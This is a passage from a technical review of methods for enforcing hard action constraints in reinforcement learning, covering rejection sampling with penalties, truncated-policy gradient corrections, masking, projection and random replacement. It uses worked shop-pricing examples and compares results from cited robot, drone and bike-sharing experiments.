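A motor torque can take any value within a range, so a program that controls a robot cannot list the infeasible torques and mask them one at a time, but it can test whether a proposed torque is feasible. Hung and colleagues built a learning method around such a test and named it ARAM, after the acceptance-rejection method and the augmented Markov decision process it combines. A Markov decision process is a formal model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. They tried ARAM on simulated robots with limits on power or torque, on a computer network with limited capacity, and on a bike-sharing scheme. Most of these limits are ceilings, which can be rewritten as floors.

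In the smaller bike task, which Hung and colleagues took from earlier research, the agent distributes 90 bikes among three stations. No station may receive more than 40, and the total may differ from 90 by at most five. An allocation of 35, 30 and 28 passes, while 38, 35 and 28 fails because it adds up to 101. The check takes one sum and a few comparisons. Projection would require solving a quadratic program to find the nearest allocation within the limits.

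### Learning from rejected actions

ARAM extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with two kinds of neural network. The actor, which is the policy, outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each state, and the program draws an action from that distribution. The critic estimates the total future reward after an action. SAC keeps past steps in a replay buffer so it can learn from each one many times. It also adds an entropy bonus to keep the actor exploring.

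The actor starts with random parameters and may put almost no probability on the feasible set, so a plain rejection filter can get stuck early in training. ARAM therefore also learns from rejected actions. When an action is rejected, the program records an imaginary step with no reward, a penalty K and no change of state, then draws again. When an action passes, the environment executes it and the program records the real reward with no penalty.

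Suppose the shop from the earlier example, whose floor is 10, proposes 8, then proposes 11 and makes a sale. ARAM stores two steps. In the first, a price of 8 earned nothing, incurred a penalty of K and left the same customer waiting. In the second, a price of 11 earned 11 and the next customer arrived. Ignoring discounting, the critic learns that proposing 8 is worth K less than starting again with the same customer, and the actor shifts away from 8.

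This avoids the mismatch in naive masking, where the learner uses the proposal policy's probabilities but has no record of the discarded actions. ARAM records every draw, so the learner can treat the proposal policy as the one that produced its data, without needing the value of Z.

Rejected draws could easily far outnumber real steps. If Z is 0.05, the program rejects 19 draws on average for every one it accepts. ARAM keeps the two in separate buffers and controls what share of each training batch comes from rejections. That share starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value every 10,000 steps, reaching about 7% after 100,000.

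The penalty also needs a weight large enough to raise the acceptance probability but not so large that the actor becomes overcautious. ARAM avoids choosing this weight in advance by keeping reward and penalty as two separate numbers. It trains one actor for all reward weights λr and penalty weights λc that sum to one, drawing new weights at random for each round of training and giving them to the networks as an extra input. The tests used 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for the penalty. When Hung and colleagues trained separate agents with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.1 and 0.9, none achieved both a high return and a high acceptance probability.

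Results changed little across K values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a fairly narrow range. Only the ratio λcK/λr affects the balance between reward and penalty, so quadrupling K has the same effect as changing λr from 0.9 to about 0.69 and λc from 0.1 to about 0.31.

### Does the penalty change the best policy?

Hung and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under the original limits is also optimal in the augmented process, whatever the weights. Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy in the augmented process picks an infeasible action in some state. The state does not change, so the policy picks the same action forever and its total is

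−λcK(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −λcK/(1−γ).

Replacing the first of these choices with any feasible action earns a reward r, and from the next step on, the total cannot be worse than paying the penalty every time. The new total is therefore at least λr·r − γλcK/(1−γ), which exceeds the old one by at least λr·r + λcK. If rewards are never negative, this is an improvement, so the original policy was not optimal.

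The proof depends on the sign of the reward. Hung and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality", because any bounded reward can be rescaled. Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best in the original process, at least if the process never ends, because adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's total equally. But in the augmented process, a rejected step always has a reward of zero, so adding a constant to the real rewards makes acting more attractive than being rejected.

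Suppose a bike scheme counts lost customers as negative rewards, and the best feasible policy averages −0.5 per step. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a K of 0.1, acting yields −0.45 per step, while proposing an impossible allocation yields only −0.01. The best policy in the augmented process therefore proposes impossible allocations forever, and a rejection filter around it would keep rejecting them without end. Adding 1 to the real rewards before building the augmented process solves the problem, since acting then yields 0.45 per step. This matters in the study because returns were negative on both bike tasks and one of the robot tasks.

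Hung and colleagues also say that the two processes share the same set of optimal policies, but this is true only when both weights are positive. If the reward has zero weight, every feasible policy is equally good, and if the penalty has zero weight, an infeasible action can tie with a feasible one that earns no reward. Random weights are almost never exactly zero.

The theorem concerns the best of all possible policies, whereas SAC trains a normal distribution with a bonus for spreading out. Such an actor usually leaves some probability outside the feasible set, and the augmented process then undervalues it. Let Q be the average weighted value of the actions that pass. The state's value V satisfies

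V = ZQ + (1−Z)(γV − λcK).

With a Z of 0.159 and ARAM's discount factor of 0.99, V is about 0.95Q − 5.0λcK. With a rejection filter, the real value is Q, because discarded draws take no time in the environment and incur no penalty there. The augmented process therefore gives an approximate value, which becomes exact as Z approaches one.

### Results and the projection step in testing

The robots are simulated, and their limits differ. Hopper has one leg, and its motors may use at most 10 units of power. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a power limit of 20. Ant has eight motors whose squared torques may add up to at most 2, and Reacher is an arm with two joints and a similar limit. In HopperVel, the one-legged robot's task is to hold a set speed. In NSFnet, the agent divides nine flows of data among eight shared links, each with a capacity of 50.

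Hung and colleagues drew 100 raw proposals from the actor at every step of a test episode and measured the fraction that were feasible. This fraction, the valid action rate, estimates Z averaged over the states the agent visits. They compared ARAM with FOCOPS, an algorithm for average constraints, after adding a projection step to FOCOPS. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Task | Return, FOCOPS | Return, ARAM | Valid rate, FOCOPS | Valid rate, ARAM |
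|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,270 | 3,070 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| HopperVel | 7 | 649 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Reacher | −5.80 | −4.78 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,080 | 8,380 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 3,060 | 5,000 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| NSFnet | 6,800 | 13,200 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Bikes, 3 stations | −1,930 | −1,650 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Bikes, 5 stations | −16,100 | −15,100 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

ARAM had higher valid rates and returns than FOCOPS on every task. Hung and colleagues conclude that limits on every action need fundamentally different methods from limits on long-run averages. The valid rates support this, but the returns are weaker evidence because some of the gap may have nothing to do with constraints. SAC reuses old steps and usually needs fewer interactions to learn than FOCOPS, which learns only from recent experience.

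The bike tasks have low valid rates partly because their feasible sets are thin. Suppose the actor proposes a total of 90 bikes on average and draws the number for each station independently. For the total to fall within five of 90 in 72% of draws, the standard deviation can be at most about 2.7 bikes per station. A larger standard deviation would let the actor explore more widely but would cause more rejections.

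ARAM did not always have the highest valid rate. NFWPO, a rival method that solves several quadratic programs in each round of training, reached 0.97 on HalfCheetah and 0.84 on the larger bike task, although its returns were often lower. ARAM's rate on HalfCheetah varied by ±0.29 between runs, so some runs must have been far below 0.78.

Average rates like these don't show how many draws the filter needs in each state. If Z were 0.72 in every state, the filter would need only 1.4 draws on average to find a feasible action. But an average of 0.78 could also come from an actor with a Z of 1 in 78% of states and 0 in the rest, and the filter would keep drawing forever in the first state where Z is 0.

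The published tests could not reveal such a problem, because Hung and colleagues added a projection step to every method during testing. If the actor's proposal broke a limit, a quadratic program moved it to the nearest feasible action. The tested version of ARAM is therefore close to a filter that draws once and falls back on projection. This hardly matters on Ant, but on the smaller bike task, 28% of proposals would need projection. The returns in the table are for this combination and may differ from those with unlimited redrawing.

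The same applies to the reported speed. On the four robot tasks with published times, ARAM took between 45 and 64 seconds to choose a million actions, while the fastest other method took between 67 and 180 seconds. These times do not closely follow the valid rates. On HalfCheetah, a method called SPre+, which also projects failed proposals, had the same valid rate as ARAM but took 254 seconds, compared with 57 for ARAM. Differences in the programs probably account for much of that gap.

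ARAM's main computational advantage is in training, where it mostly solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than competing methods. The advantage also held in a larger version of the network task, with 20 flows and 30 links.

### A limit on the number of draws

Stolz and colleagues object that rejection sampling cannot guarantee when it will finish. ARAM's penalty makes long runs of failures less likely but does not limit their length. A robot may also reach a state unlike any in its actor's training, where Z suddenly drops from a high value.

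They address this with the combined sampler described earlier, which switches to a random walk after 100 failed draws. The walk starts at a feasible point. At each step, it picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line through its current position in that direction leaves the set, and draws its next position between them according to the policy's distribution along the line. After enough steps, the distribution of the position almost exactly matches the truncated policy, wherever the walk began.

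The number of steps grows with at most the cube of the number of dimensions, provided the set is not too elongated. Convexity matters because the part of any line inside a convex set is a single segment. If the feasible set consists of separate convex pieces, the program can choose a piece in proportion to its probability under the policy and then sample within it.

The combined sampler needs the walk much more often when Z is small. With a Z of 0.159, all 100 draws fail about three times in 100 million. With a Z of 0.01, they all fail 37% of the time, and with a Z of 0.001, 90% of the time. The sampler's running time is predictable in all these cases, but training slows down a lot if the policy spends most of its time where Z is low.

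### A normal policy with a floor of 10

A sampler that returns feasible actions does not by itself tell the learner how to update. Stolz and colleagues do not record rejected draws, so they train the truncated policy directly and need its probabilities. As with the five discrete prices, its score is

∇log π(a) − ∇log Z.

Suppose the shop draws prices from a normal distribution with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, and its floor is 10. Z is 0.159, and the accepted prices average 10.53. With a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary score for the mean is the price minus the mean, so a price of 10.2 has a score of 1.2. The gradient of log Z is the height of the normal curve at the floor divided by Z, or 0.242/0.159 = 1.53. Subtracting this from 1.2 gives −0.33.

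The correction reverses the direction of the update. After a good sale at 10.2, a learner that ignores the filter raises its mean, because 10.2 is above the current mean of 9. But the prices customers see average 10.53, so a good sale at 10.2 is a reason to lower the mean, and the corrected score does so. *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) derives the general rule that, for normal policies on bounded sets, the score is centred on the average of the truncated policy rather than on the mean parameter.

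Stolz and colleagues omit the second logarithm in their formal statement of the problem and subtract the gradient of Z itself. In this example that would give 1.2 − 0.24 = 0.96, which still has the wrong sign. They kept the slip in the published conference version, but their formula for the approximation includes the logarithm.

As with naive masking, the effect of the missing correction cancels out over many sales if the advantages are exact. But real advantages are noisy estimates, and the uncorrected score amplifies the noise. The average squared score is 0.20 with the correction and 2.53 without it, so noise that does not depend on the price adds about 13 times as much variance to the updates when the correction is missing.

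### Estimating the correction by sampling

Some feasible sets have no usable formula from which to calculate Z. In *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to station emergency vehicles in a city. A vehicle may move only to a neighbouring district, and vehicles that work together must stay close. Checking whether one allocation is valid is simple, but describing all the valid ones might take exponentially many inequalities.

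Chen and colleagues derive the same correction and estimate it from the draws. In each state, the program draws a batch of actions and discards the invalid ones. The average of the remaining actions' ordinary scores estimates ∇log Z. In the price example, accepted prices exceed the mean of 9 by 1.53 on average, which equals the correction.

Their published formula then divides this average by the acceptance rate, Z. This appears to be a mistake, because conditioning on acceptance already includes that division. With a Z of 0.159, the extra division would turn a correction of 1.53 into 9.6. The error is harmless when Z is near one or when the advantages average zero, which may be why the method still worked.

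Without correction, the number of valid actions in each batch fell rapidly, and the program could crash when none were left. This would be expected if the estimated advantages were negative on average, because the uncorrected update then lowers Z.

The study also shows that a filter can take less computation than a mask when there are many possible allocations. In the largest task, with 1,000 possible allocations, the mask had to test all of them at every step, while the filter tested a batch of 64. The masked agent needed fewer rounds of training. But on a task with 729 allocations, where Chen and colleagues plotted results against time, the agent with the filter learned about ten times faster.

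### Boxes around the feasible set

Stolz and colleagues calculate Z and the entropy from the shape of the feasible set. If each action dimension has its own lower and upper limit, the set is a box. For a Gaussian policy with independent dimensions, Z is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities and the entropy is a sum of one-dimensional entropies, all of which have exact formulas.

For other convex sets, they fit one box inside the set and another around it. The true Z and the entropy of the truncated policy must each lie between the two boxes' values. Their combined estimate gives the outer box a weight of 1/2^d in d dimensions and the inner box the rest, so in two dimensions the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. The outer box gets less weight in higher dimensions because a convex set typically fills a smaller fraction of it. On the 6,000 random test problems, the combined estimate of Z had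 the lowest median error in every dimension from two to six.

Entropy matters for SAC because SAC rewards it to encourage exploration. In the price example, the proposal policy has an entropy of 1.42 (using natural logarithms), but the prices customers see have an entropy of 0.34. A learner that uses the first number rewards the policy for variety that the final prices do not have. Raising the mean of a normal distribution does not change its entropy, but it raises the entropy of the truncated policy because more of the curve lies above the floor. The correct bonus therefore encourages a higher Z.

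Stolz and colleagues extend the method to irregular sets by covering them with many small boxes. Their entropy formula for this case should weight each box's entropy by the box's share of the probability, but the published version omits these weights. For a uniform distribution from 0 to 4, split into two halves, it gives log 8 instead of log 4.

Their version of SAC also misestimates how a small change in the actor's mean would change an action, which SAC needs to update the actor. For an unfiltered normal draw, SAC computes the action as the mean plus random noise and holds the noise fixed, so raising the mean by 0.1 raises the action by 0.1. Stolz and colleagues apply the same rule to accepted draws, although the mean also affects which noise values pass the filter. In the price example, raising the mean from 9 to 9.1 raises the average accepted price by only about 0.02, so the rule overstates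 the effect about fivefold. Direct sampling with the distribution function F, which works for boxes, avoids this error.

### Seeker and quadrotor tasks

Stolz and colleagues tested their corrections on three simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each method. In the two Seeker tasks, an agent moves towards a goal in two or three dimensions while avoiding obstacles. In the third, the agent keeps a quadrotor drone near a target state despite disturbances. They trained agents with PPO and SAC and represented the feasible set as either a box or a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Some agents used corrected probabilities and entropies, and the others used the proposal policy's.

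In both Seeker tasks, the uncorrected agents failed to learn with either algorithm. In two dimensions, the best agents estimated Z from the outer box. In three dimensions, returns were lower overall, and the outer box outperformed the other estimates by a much larger margin.

This is surprising because the outer box had the largest errors in the numerical tests above two dimensions. Stolz and colleagues suggest that very small values of Z make the calculation unstable, so an estimate that is slightly too high is safer.

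The quadrotor results were more mixed. With PPO, the exact box formulas gave the highest returns, and the uncorrected box agent improved at first and then failed. The uncorrected PPO agent with a polytope did slightly better than all three approximations. With SAC, the exact box formulas and the inner-box estimate did best. The uncorrected polytope agent learned at first and then stalled, and the uncorrected box agent did not learn at all.

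The exception may have occurred because the box estimates added their own errors, while in PPO the error from ignoring Z partly cancels out. It shows that a rough correction can be worse than none, although the exact correction was better than no correction in every comparison.

Stolz and colleagues give two reasons why uncorrected agents do badly. The updates can point in the wrong direction, as in the price example, and accepted actions often have a low probability under the proposal policy, which they say can make the gradient small. The second reason seems doubtful for a normal policy, whose score grows with the distance from the mean. In the price example, the uncorrected scores are larger than the corrected ones, so noise seems a more likely problem than small updates.

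### Penalising rejections or correcting for Z

ARAM and the correction for Z are both consistent, because each updates the policy that its recorded draws came from. ARAM records every draw and updates the proposal policy, while Stolz and colleagues record only accepted draws and update the truncated policy.

The two methods can still push the proposal policy in opposite directions. Suppose the shop's best price is 10, the lowest it may charge, and the policy's standard deviation is fixed at 1. The table shows how the average accepted price depends on the policy's mean.

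| Policy mean | Z | Average draws | Average accepted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.841 | 1.2 | 11.29 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 2 | 10.80 |
| 9 | 0.159 | 6.3 | 10.53 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 44 | 10.37 |
| 7 | 0.0013 | 741 | 10.28 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 3.5 million | 10.19 |

The corrected update brings accepted prices closer to 10 by moving the mean further below the floor. Each step improves the prices customers see but slows the filter, so with a pure rejection filter, a correct update can eventually stall the program. A shop can avoid the delay by sampling directly above the floor, and a robot with a convex feasible set can switch to a random walk.

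ARAM's penalty pushes the mean up instead. With a standard deviation of 1, a 98% acceptance probability requires a mean of about 12, far above the best price. The actor can bring the mean close to 10 only by reducing the standard deviation, which makes it explore less. If the best action is well inside the feasible set, this conflict disappears and both methods should work.

ARAM therefore suits problems where the agent can only test actions one at a time and most proposals can be kept inside the limits. The correction for Z suits problems with a known feasible set, preferably a box, that a program can sample from efficiently even when Z is tiny.

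### When the limit arrives after training

Both methods assume that the limits exist during training. But a kitchen robot may have to avoid a glass that was not there when it learned its task, and retraining it for every new obstacle would be impractical. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) enforces new limits on an already trained policy by combining rejection with projection.

Their policies use flow matching, in which a neural network gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. CS-Pi draws a sequence and tests it. If the sequence fails, CS-Pi projects it onto the feasible set, adds some noise, and runs the policy again from there. The policy can then turn the projected movement back into one that suits the task. The further the projection moved the sequence, the more noise CS-Pi adds. The method would be the same as projection if it added no noise, and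 the same as ordinary rejection if it replaced the sequence entirely with noise.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that moves a cube from a shelf to a table among obstacles that were absent in training. A trial counts as a safe success if the arm completes the task without a collision. The table gives results for 150 trials per method.

| Method | Safe success | Collisions | Network calls per trial |
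|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Rejection, up to 100 redraws | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
| CS-Pi, up to 5 rounds | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

Rejection used 36 times as many network calls as projection and still had far more collisions, presumably because it often ran out of redraws. It did better than projection in one of the five obstacle layouts, a single pillar, where its safe success rate was 83% compared with projection's 63%. Projection rarely caused a collision, but it often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle.

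CS-Pi does not sample from the truncated policy, because each round pulls the next draw towards the last projection. The policy assigned CS-Pi's movements a higher average likelihood than its own unrestricted draws, which suggests that CS-Pi favours the most typical movements. This helps a robot that only has to complete a task, but could hinder one that is still exploring. Bhattacharya and colleagues have not proved that the rounds converge, so after five failures the program executes the projected movement.

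They also tried CS-Pi on a real robot arm that had to put an apple on a plate. The arm succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials with CS-Pi, compared with 8 with projection and 2 without enforcement. With so few trials, the lead over projection is inconclusive.

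## A quadrotor trained with masking, projection and replacement

The robot experiments used different safety checks, so we can't tell from them how much the enforcement method itself matters. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement using the same safety check on two simulated balancing tasks. In one, the agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, it sets the thrust and tilt of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to keep it hovering at one point despite random disturbances. The simulated drone moves only up, down and sideways.

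For each task, they computed one set of safe states. An action passes the check if it keeps the system inside that set under any disturbance within the assumed limits.

They trained agents with five algorithms. SAC and one version of PPO chose from a continuous range of actions, and a second version of PPO chose from a finite list. TD3 trains a policy that outputs a single action for each state, with random noise added for exploration. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-term value of every action on a finite list and usually picks the action with the highest value. They trained each configuration with ten different random seeds, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

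With a DQN, the program has to mask unsafe actions both when the agent chooses an action and during the update. The update estimates future reward from the best action in the next state, and without the mask, that estimate could be based on an action the agent will never be allowed to take.

### Three ways to reshape a continuous policy

Suppose the shop may charge any price from 7 to 15, its floor is 10, and its policy is a normal distribution with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of the prices it proposes fall below the floor. Projection raises each of these to exactly 10, while random replacement swaps each for a random price between 10 and 15. The average price is 10.08 with projection, 12.19 with replacement, and 10.53 with the truncated policy.

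Probability piles up at the boundary of the feasible set, and on the quadrotor an action there often leads to a state with few safe actions, so the next proposal is more likely to be unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the feasible set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors then sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable, so the program needed a fallback.

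Since they found no continuous mask in the literature, they devised the rescaling mask described earlier:

new action = lower safe limit + (action − lower limit) × (safe width / full width).

In several dimensions, the program applies this formula to each one separately, so the safe set must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Krasowski and colleagues also require the box to have the same centre as the full range. This condition is awkward for a floor, because a floor removes actions from one side only. The shop's full range is centred at 11, so the largest interval above the floor with the same centre runs from 10 to 12, and the shop can no longer set prices above 12, though its full range extends to 15. The formula changes a proposal of 9 to 10.50 and a proposal of 12, which was already acceptable, to 11.25.

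### Four training records

When the executed action differs from the proposed one, the programmer must decide what the learner records. Suppose the shop proposes a price of 8, the filter replaces it with 11, and the customer buys.

| Training record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 8 | 11 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 8 | 11 minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 11 | 11 |
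| Both | 8, and separately 11 | 11 minus a penalty for 8, and 11 for 11 |

The policy did propose 8, and the proposed-action record correctly describes what happens when it does, even though no customer ever paid 8. PPO requires this kind of record because it is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns from actions drawn from its current policy. No correction for Z is necessary, because projection and replacement give every proposal a recorded outcome.

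The executed-action record correctly pairs a price with its revenue, but the policy did not choose that price. That should matter less for off-policy algorithms such as TD3, SAC and DQN, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues used only the proposed-action record for masking.

### Rewards and interventions

All three methods prevented every safety violation during and after training. Without enforcement, trained quadrotor agents that used continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%.

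Replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward during quadrotor training, averaged over the five algorithms. The table shows rewards after training, using the proposed-action record. Values closer to zero are better. The brackets give the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
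| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, finite list | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20, with intervention rates of 5% and 52%.

Projection did better than replacement with continuous PPO, and masking did best with TD3. Many of the gaps between methods are small compared with the variation between test episodes, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.16. The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice of enforcement method. PPO with a finite list of actions and no enforcement scored −0.11 after training and committed no violations in the tests, although nothing guaranteed that it would avoid them during training.

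Krasowski and colleagues calculate the intervention rate differently for masks, because a mask of this kind changes almost every action. They compare the average size of the safe action set during an episode with its size when the drone hovers at the target. This measures how far the drone strays towards states with few safe actions, and cannot be used to tell whether a mask intervenes more often than projection does.

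The training record made a large difference. The next table averages the final quadrotor rewards over all five algorithms.

| Training record | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Executed action | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Both | −0.24 | −0.24 |

A constant penalty for each intervention raised the average reward for both methods, but not for every algorithm. With TD3 and random replacement, for example, the reward fell slightly, from −0.19 to −0.21.

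The poor averages for the executed-action record come mainly from PPO. With random replacement, this record raised PPO's intervention rate from 23% to 86% for continuous actions and from 2% to 82% for a finite list of actions. The three off-policy algorithms did not have this problem, and with projection they all scored slightly better when trained on the executed action than on the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty record where possible and the executed-action record only for off-policy learning.

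On the pendulum, most combinations ended with similar rewards, between about −0.06 and −0.15. The clearest exception was again PPO with projection when the executed action was recorded.

### Why random replacement did well

One likely reason that random replacement beat projection is that it contains a hidden penalty for unsafe proposals. Suppose the shop chooses among five prices again, and its expected revenue per customer is 6 at a price of 10, 5 at 11 and 1 at 12. With projection, proposing 8 earns 6, as much as proposing the best price. With random replacement, proposing 8 earns only 4 on average, so the learner has a reason to stop proposing it. A random feasible action can never do better on average than the best feasible action, and it usually does worse. This fits the low intervention rates under replacement, and it may also explain why an explicit penalty improved projection slightly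 more than it improved replacement.

The tasks probably helped too. The safe states surround the point where the drone should hover, so almost any safe action keeps it fairly close to its goal. Random replacement would hurt performance more in a task where most safe actions achieve nothing.

The mask's shape may explain its weaker results. A centred box can leave out many safe actions, and a policy cannot learn to use actions the mask never produces. Krasowski and colleagues note that the mask performed well on the pendulum, where the action is a single number, but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. They did not test the same mask with a better-fitting shape, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the box.

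Krasowski and colleagues argue that their findings are likely to carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a small model plus a disturbance term. This is a reasonable argument for the safety check, which needs only a model that covers the real behaviour. It supports the ranking of the three methods less well, because the ranking also depends on the reward, the algorithm and the shape of the safe set. Two balancing tasks with one or two action dimensions are not enough to establish that ranking. Which replacement action works best is also uncertain. Random actions beat a fail-safe controller with every algorithm except continuous PPO, but they cite a study of energy management in which the fail-safe controller did better.

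### Masks that fit other shapes

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) developed continuous masks that do not need a box. Its quadrotor agent sets two rotor thrusts directly. The sum of the thrusts lifts the drone and the difference turns it, so whether one thrust is safe depends on the other. This makes the feasible set a slanted shape that a box fits badly. When the researchers tried to restrict the feasible set to a box, their calculation often found no solution.

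Their **ray mask** works for any convex set whose centre and boundary a program can calculate. It draws a line from the centre of the feasible set through the proposed action and shrinks the distance from the centre. The shrinking factor is the distance to the edge of the feasible set divided by the distance to the edge of the full range, both along that line. In the shop, the feasible prices run from 10 to 15 and have their centre at 12.50. For a proposal of 9, the two distances are 2.50 and 5.50, so the new price is

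12.50 − (2.50/5.50) × 3.50 = 10.91.

A proposal of 14 stays at 14, because above the centre both ranges end at 15. The shop keeps all its acceptable prices.

Each final price comes from exactly one proposal, so the log-probability of the final action equals that of the proposal plus a term for how much the mask stretches or squeezes the range at that point. This term does not depend on the policy's parameters and disappears from the gradient, so PPO can use the ordinary score without calculating Z.

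The **generator mask** needs the feasible set to be a zonotope, a convex shape formed by adding line segments together around a centre. Two segments in a plane make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and the program starts at the centre and moves along each segment by the corresponding amount to get the action. If the policy is normal, the actions also follow a normal distribution with a simple formula. If there are more segments than action dimensions, different outputs can produce the same action, so the score needs an adjustment.

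Stolz and colleagues also tried sampling from the truncated policy, but left out the gradient of log Z, an omission they later corrected. They compared these methods with random replacement, training ten PPO agents for each method. The table shows average returns after training. Seeker is the obstacle-avoidance task described earlier, and Walker2D is a two-legged robot with a limit on the total power of its joints.

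| Task | Feasible share of actions | No enforcement | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Quadrotor, two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Quadrotor, three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

The better masks only matched random replacement on the quadrotors but far outperformed it on the other two tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on Seeker and the two quadrotors, that masks outperform replacement when the feasible share is not too small. Walker2D does not fit that pattern, since it has the smallest share and the masks' largest lead. The results may be better explained by how much harm a random feasible action does. It does little harm to a drone that only has to stay near one point, but it can easily trip a walking robot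 or send a seeker away from its goal.

The generator mask probably did worse than the ray mask on Walker2D because its policy had to output 36 numbers to control six joint torques. In early tests with 12 segments, the generator mask did better than the ray mask, even though fewer segments cover less of the feasible set. Compared with ordinary PPO, training on this task took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and 2.5 times as long with random replacement. Sampling from the truncated policy by a random walk took about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

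Both masks also change actions that were already feasible, which raises the intervention rate. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two versions of the ray mask, one that left safe actions alone and one that moved all actions smoothly. The smooth version led to better final policies on a pendulum and in an energy system, though it learned more slowly at first in the energy system. This result suggests that a low intervention rate is not a good target in itself, although it often accompanied high rewards in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues.

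### The zero-gradient problem

Projection sends many proposals to the same action. In the shop, proposals of 7, 8 and 9 all become 10 and earn the same revenue. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing and show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that it can stop a policy from improving.

The problem is easiest to see in an algorithm such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action. TD3 calculates how a small change in that action would change its estimated value. Let u be the proposed price, g(u) = max(u, 10) the price after projection, and q the estimated value of the price the customer pays. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in u is

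g′(u) × q′(g(u)).

If the policy proposes 8 and the best price is 12, q′(10) is positive, since raising the price from 10 would help. But g′(8) is zero, because a proposal of 8.10 still leads to a price of 10. The product is zero, so the policy stays at 8 and the shop keeps charging 10.

With several dimensions, only part of the gradient may disappear. Suppose the shop prices two products, each with a floor of 10, and proposes 8 and 12. The second price can still improve. If the shop proposes 8 and 9, both derivatives are zero, so neither price can move. In general, the policy loses the part of the gradient that points straight out of the feasible set, and at a corner it can lose the whole gradient.

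A random policy is less vulnerable, because some of its proposals may land above the floor and show that higher prices earn more. If revenue rises by 1 for each unit of price, raising the mean of a normal policy by a small amount raises expected revenue by Z times that amount. Z is 0.159 when the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the signal is weaker but still useful. If the mean is 5 instead, Z is about 0.0000003, so the policy is as stuck as a deterministic one.

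### Filter in the environment or in the policy

A programmer can treat the projection step as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the policy proposes 8, and the learning algorithm learns from experience what reward follows. In the second, the policy's final output is 10, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection, as in the formula above.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. It defines a "filtered" decision process, in which the transition and reward after a proposed action are those of the filtered action. Its perfect filter intervenes only when the proposed action would immediately take the system out of the largest set of states that it can stay in safely. This filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy runs exactly as it would without the filter.

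Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same under both arrangements. Any given proposal policy leads to the same prices for customers under both, and the filter does not change a policy that proposes only feasible prices.

Some algorithms even make identical updates in both arrangements. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a random policy and a critic that estimates only the value of states. The states and rewards are the same in both arrangements. The score is also the same, because projection puts positive probability on the boundary, which has no ordinary density, so the correct gradient uses the score of the original proposal. Two A2C programs, one for each arrangement, will therefore learn exactly the same policy if they start with the same parameters and use the same random draws.

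The two arrangements differ in TD3 because its critic estimates the value of actions. With the filter in the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. All proposals below 10 have the same value, so a perfect critic would be flat there and give the policy a zero gradient. But a neural network usually fits this flat region imperfectly, and the remaining slope may lead the policy back towards feasible actions. With the filter in the policy, the zero gradient comes from the projection formula, so errors in the critic can't remove it. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected the problem to do more harm when the filter is in the policy.

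### Experiments with a penalty critic

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If w is 0.5 and the filter raises proposals of 8 and 9 to 10, the penalties are 2 and 0.5. The higher proposal now loses less reward, so training pushes the policy upward.

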